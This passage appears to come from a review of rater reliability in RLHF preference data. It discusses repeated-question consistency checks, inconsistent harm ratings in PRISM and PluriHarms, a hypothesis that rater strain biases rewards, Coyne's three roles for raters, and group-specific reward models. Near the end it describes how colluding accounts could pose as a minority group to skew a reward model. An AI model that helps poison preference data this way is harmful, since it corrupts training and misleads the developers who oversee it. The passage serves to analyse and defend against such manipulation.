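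A developer can also measure a rater's consistency, rather than their agreement with other people, by showing them the same question again and checking whether the answer changes. In the table, the second showing reverses the order of the two responses, and raters with a preference follow that preference 90% of the time.

| Rater | Gives the same answer again | Agrees with the majority's preference |
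|---|---|---|
| Shares the majority's preference | 82% | 90% |
| Honestly prefers the opposite | 82% | 10% |
| Inverts the majority's preference out of malice | 82% | 10% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left-hand response | 0% | 50% |

Asking raters the same question more than once distinguishes those who have a preference from those who click at random or by position, but not honest dissenters from malicious raters, because both answer consistently.

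They also miss raters who consistently misunderstand the task. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, so each can answer consistently while judging something different. The remedy is to find out how raters read the instructions and then improve those instructions, because reliability weights don't correct the misunderstanding.

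*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers direct evidence that self-review and peer review find different problems. It studied language inference, in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Annotators reassessed their own labels and explanations as well as those of their peers. Of the 153 rejected "neutral" labels, 92 were rejected only by peers. Some disagreement remained after both checks, with an average of 1.50 accepted labels per item after self-review and 1.28 after peer review.

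Repeated questions use up part of the annotation budget. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In the table, a rater with a preference would give about 16 matching answers in 20 repeats, and a random rater would give 10. MultiPref's raters average 184 labels each, so repeating 5–8% would yield only 9 to 15 repeats per rater.

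### Inconsistency and judgments of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues measured rater inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used a text-similarity model to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

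These figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same prompt and the same response, so many of the others may have deserved different scores. In 44 pairs, the prompt, response and language model were identical, but the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 were non-attitudes, meaning scores with no real preference behind them. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out. Other readers might classify some cases differently.

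PluriHarms also compared raters' scores for prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. This part of the analysis used only three pairs of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a separate measure of consistency. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided the variance of the rater's scores by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's scores. The more consistent raters, whose ratio was below the median, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. If inconsistency is noise, it doesn't cancel out, because the less consistent raters are also more permissive.

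However, the ratio doesn't use repeated questions, and it can make a rater who draws careful distinctions look inconsistent. Suppose one theme contains five mild and five severe prompts, and another contains ten harmless ones. A strict rater gives 90 to everything in the first theme and 10 to everything in the second. A lenient rater gives 90 only to the five severe prompts and 10 to the rest. Both apply their standards perfectly, but in the first theme the strict rater has a ratio of 0 and the lenient one a ratio of about 1.4. Their average harm scores across all 20 prompts are 50 and 30. The strict rater therefore looks more consistent and also gives higher harm scores, which is the pattern in PluriHarms. Some of the 13-point gap may come from the measure.

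The finding that filtering flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts uses the same ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only low-ratio raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of only high-ratio raters flipped it on 11. They don't explain how these counts give 18.6%. If that figure combines both groups, removing the high-ratio raters flipped only about 11% of verdicts. Drawing panels from a random half of the raters would also flip some close verdicts, but the analysis doesn't include this comparison. They leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a trained reward model.

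Their results are also evidence against treating reliability as a fixed trait of a person. Demographic and psychological variables explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, which varied far more between themes than between raters.

### When working conditions shift everyone's answers

Errors that many raters share are harder to detect, because the people making them agree with one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what might happen if long exposure to distressing material changed what raters reward. They suggest that raters under strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. If a share f of the labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing such a response by δ, the overall chance becomes

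p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the chance without any strain. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even preference becomes 53%, which is a margin of 0.12. Like other systematic errors, this shift doesn't average out, even if every rater works independently.

Training can turn a small margin into a larger change in behaviour. If a penalty of strength λ keeps the language model close to its starting version, the odds of producing the favoured response rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ) at the theoretical optimum. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 3.3.

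Shared conditions can also make a dataset less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the standard formula for clustered surveys gives

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

effectively independent raters. The correlation makes the result less certain but doesn't change the average shift.

When strain shifts raters' choices, agreement-based weights can't reveal the shift and may penalise the raters it hasn't affected. Suppose seven of ten raters are under strain and choose the validating response 70% of the time, while the other three choose it 45% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational model that gives the seven a reliability of 1 would give the three a reliability of −0.24. Testing the reward model on held-out labels wouldn't help if the same people supplied them. Repeating a question would reveal the shift only if the rater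 saw it once under strain and once when not under strain.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no data of their own. The values of f, δ and the correlation are illustrative. The evidence that annotation work can cause psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. Their proposed pilot would test whether certain features of model output can be measured reliably, but not whether raters' working conditions caused them.

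A direct test would need timestamps, rater identifiers and a record of what each rater had recently seen. A developer could then randomly assign comparable questions to the beginning or end of a shift and check whether the same raters' choices changed. Without random assignment, a change might instead reflect harder or more distressing prompts arriving at particular times.

### What the raters are there to do

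Whether dissent is an error depends on why the developer asked for people's judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers could review. They may provide evidence about facts or a community's views. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the wider population, to help decide how the system should behave. The table uses Coyne's examples, and the last column applies the distinction to reliability weights.

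| Role | Example | Is disagreement with the majority a reason for a lower weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Whether the tone should be excited or neutral | Only if the designers agree with the majority |
| Evidence about facts | Whether a medication dosage is correct | Often, if most of the raters are competent |
| Evidence about a community | Whether repeating offensive song lyrics causes offence | No, because the split is what the developer wants to measure |
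| Authority | Whether to take a stance on who won the 2020 US election | No, because a representative doesn't have to agree with the others |

In the example of brief and detailed answers, a company could reasonably treat length as its own choice, and it should then compare the raters' choices with its designers' choices. If the designers prefer detailed answers, the three raters are the reliable ones and the reliability model has assigned higher reliability to the wrong group. OpenAI followed the extension model when it selected raters for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. Coyne reports that OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off.

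If the company instead wants to know what its users prefer, the result it needs is that seven in ten prefer brief answers. A reliability model would hide the preference of the other three. It would also undermine the authority of the company's decision, even if the company decides by majority vote. Coyne points out that people who lose one vote have more reason to accept the result if they may be in the majority on other issues. Reliability weights take away their chance to win on those issues when disagreeing about length reduces a rater's influence on everything else.

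A dataset's original purpose can therefore affect which labels a developer should remove. Coyne quotes Anthropic as saying that it mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit when it collected its comparisons. Fujisawa and colleagues later removed suspected mislabels from the resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, but some of these may have been honest applications of an unusual interpretation. Labels from random clicking have a weaker claim to influence in any of the three roles, but a developer should identify them through repeated questions or similar evidence rather than through disagreement with other raters.

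### Separate rewards for separate groups

One response to the problem is to stop fitting a single reward. A mixture model assumes that raters belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own scores. If π_k is the share of raters in group k, the probability of one rater's labels is

Σ_k π_k Π_i σ(m_ik)

where m_ik is the margin that group k's scores give to the rater's recorded choice in comparison i. In the example, the model can learn a margin of 2.20 for brief answers in a group of seven and the reverse in a group of three. It needs several labels from each person to do so. With one label per person, a 66% share for brief answers is equally consistent with two opposed groups and with a single group that mildly prefers brevity.

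Another option is to use groups that the developer already knows. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes one correct label per item for each group. Each rater has a competence, the probability that they report their group's label rather than answer out of habit. A rater who differs from the majority but agrees with their own group can therefore keep a high competence. The method estimates labels, so a developer would still have to train a reward model for each group or combine the groups.

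Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, 80% of them in a majority group, who labelled 500 items with five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, methods that assume one correct answer, such as Dawid and Skene's, remained accurate for the majority but became less accurate for the minority. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its estimates of rater competence correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one correct answer.

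The minority's labels were still less accurate because there were fewer of them. With five random raters per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of items have no minority rater at all. When an item has only one, it is hard to tell that rater's opinion from a mistake. When real disagreement was very rare, NUTMEG also overestimated it, so it preserved some errors as opinions. Group-specific reward models are similarly limited by having less data. If a fifth of the labels come from one group, the standard error of its separately estimated scores is about 2.2 times what the full dataset would give.

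A colluding group can look like a legitimate minority, which is the greatest difficulty for security. A single reward with a reliability of −1 for three raters predicts the same labels as two groups with opposite rewards, so the labels don't show which description is right. If the groups differ on only some topics, separate rewards fit better than a single reward with one reliability per rater, but they also fit accounts that manipulate only one topic. Ivey and colleagues mention that developers could infer groups from behaviour when demographic information is missing. Colluding accounts could then create a group by acting alike.

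How a developer combines the groups affects how much influence such accounts gain. Coyne describes a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives priority to groups with worse cumulative loss. This could protect a neglected minority, but it could also give extra weight to a group of random clickers, because their labels are hard to predict. Random labels have an average loss of at least 0.69, about twice the 0.33 for people who follow a preference 90% of the time and whose preference the model has learned.

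Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts each rater's response and lets the developer choose which groups make up the jury and in what proportion. Creating extra accounts therefore doesn't add seats on the jury, though accounts that falsely claim to belong to a group could still distort the predictions for that group.

A developer can investigate a suspicious minority by recruiting new raters whose identity and independence it can verify. If 30% of users really prefer detailed answers, about 15 people in a random sample of 50 should share that preference, give or take three. If the original three raters were accounts run by one person, the preference may be much rarer in the new sample. This works less well for small minorities, because a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing a preference held by 1% of users. Its absence would then be only weak evidence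 that the original raters were dishonest.
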